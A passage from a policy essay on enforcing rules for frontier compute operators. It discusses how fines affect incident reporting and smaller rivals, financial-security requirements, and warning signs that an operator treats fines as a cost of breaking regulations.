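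Large fines can also discourage people from reporting incidents. Engineers who notice that a safeguard has failed may keep quiet if a report could cost their employer $1 billion, and the regulator loses the warning it most needs. US aviation regulators deal with this by waiving penalties for most pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a system that NASA runs. A compute regulator could protect honest reports of accidents in the same way and keep the heavy fines for operators that hide them.

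Compliance terms may burden smaller rivals most. TechFreedom's *Facebook just bought a $5 billion moat around its business model* describes the settlement's compliance programme as elaborate and expensive. Its title reflects the worry that only a giant can afford such terms, which then protect it from competitors. A $100 million annual programme would cost the reference operator 0.1% of its revenue, but it would cost CoreWeave almost 0.8%.

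Chopra wanted a tougher settlement but shared part of this concern. He wrote that large companies can pay for settlements that make headlines, while small ones that cannot pay face the regulator's full powers. The FTC had charged the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, while releasing Facebook's own executives from liability.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring companies to show financial security before licensing can improve decisions about risky activities but may shut out companies with few assets, even when their work would be worthwhile. That drawback looks acceptable for frontier computing, since anyone who builds a one-gigawatt site has already raised about $44 billion. The requirement would be harder to justify for a startup that rents a few thousand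 chips.

According to Living Economics, most people will obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right rule may matter more than the exact penalty. That is probably true of routine licence conditions. The argument is weaker when a single violation can earn $600 million, because the regulator then has to deter the least law-abiding operator as well as the typical one.

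### Signs that an operator is paying to break the rules

A regulator rarely sees a document as frank as Meta's, but inspections, audits and whistleblowers can reveal several signs:

- The operator budgets for fines before anyone has begun an investigation. Setting money aside afterwards is normal, since accounting rules require it once a loss is probable.
- It commits the same breach again after a fine, perhaps at a different site or through a different subsidiary.
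- Compliance staff need approval from sales or product teams, or have a limit on how much revenue they may give up.
- The operator obeys the rule mainly at sites where it expects an inspection.
- It pays quickly and changes nothing. Procedures, staffing and the security budget look the same a year later.
- Managers keep their bonuses for a launch that depended on a violation.

None of these signs is conclusive alone. An operator may pay quickly because it accepts that it was wrong, and a repeated breach may come from incompetence. If several signs appear together, the regulator should re-estimate the operator's gain and the chance of detection, because it probably set the first too low or the second too high. The UK's planned rules would let regulators consider a pattern of non-compliance when setting a penalty. If the recalculated fine exceeds the cap, the regulator should turn to suspension.

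Once operators learn that inspectors read budgets and board papers, their lawyers will advise them not to write such comparisons down. Operators will find it harder to hide repeated breaches that the regulator has recorded.
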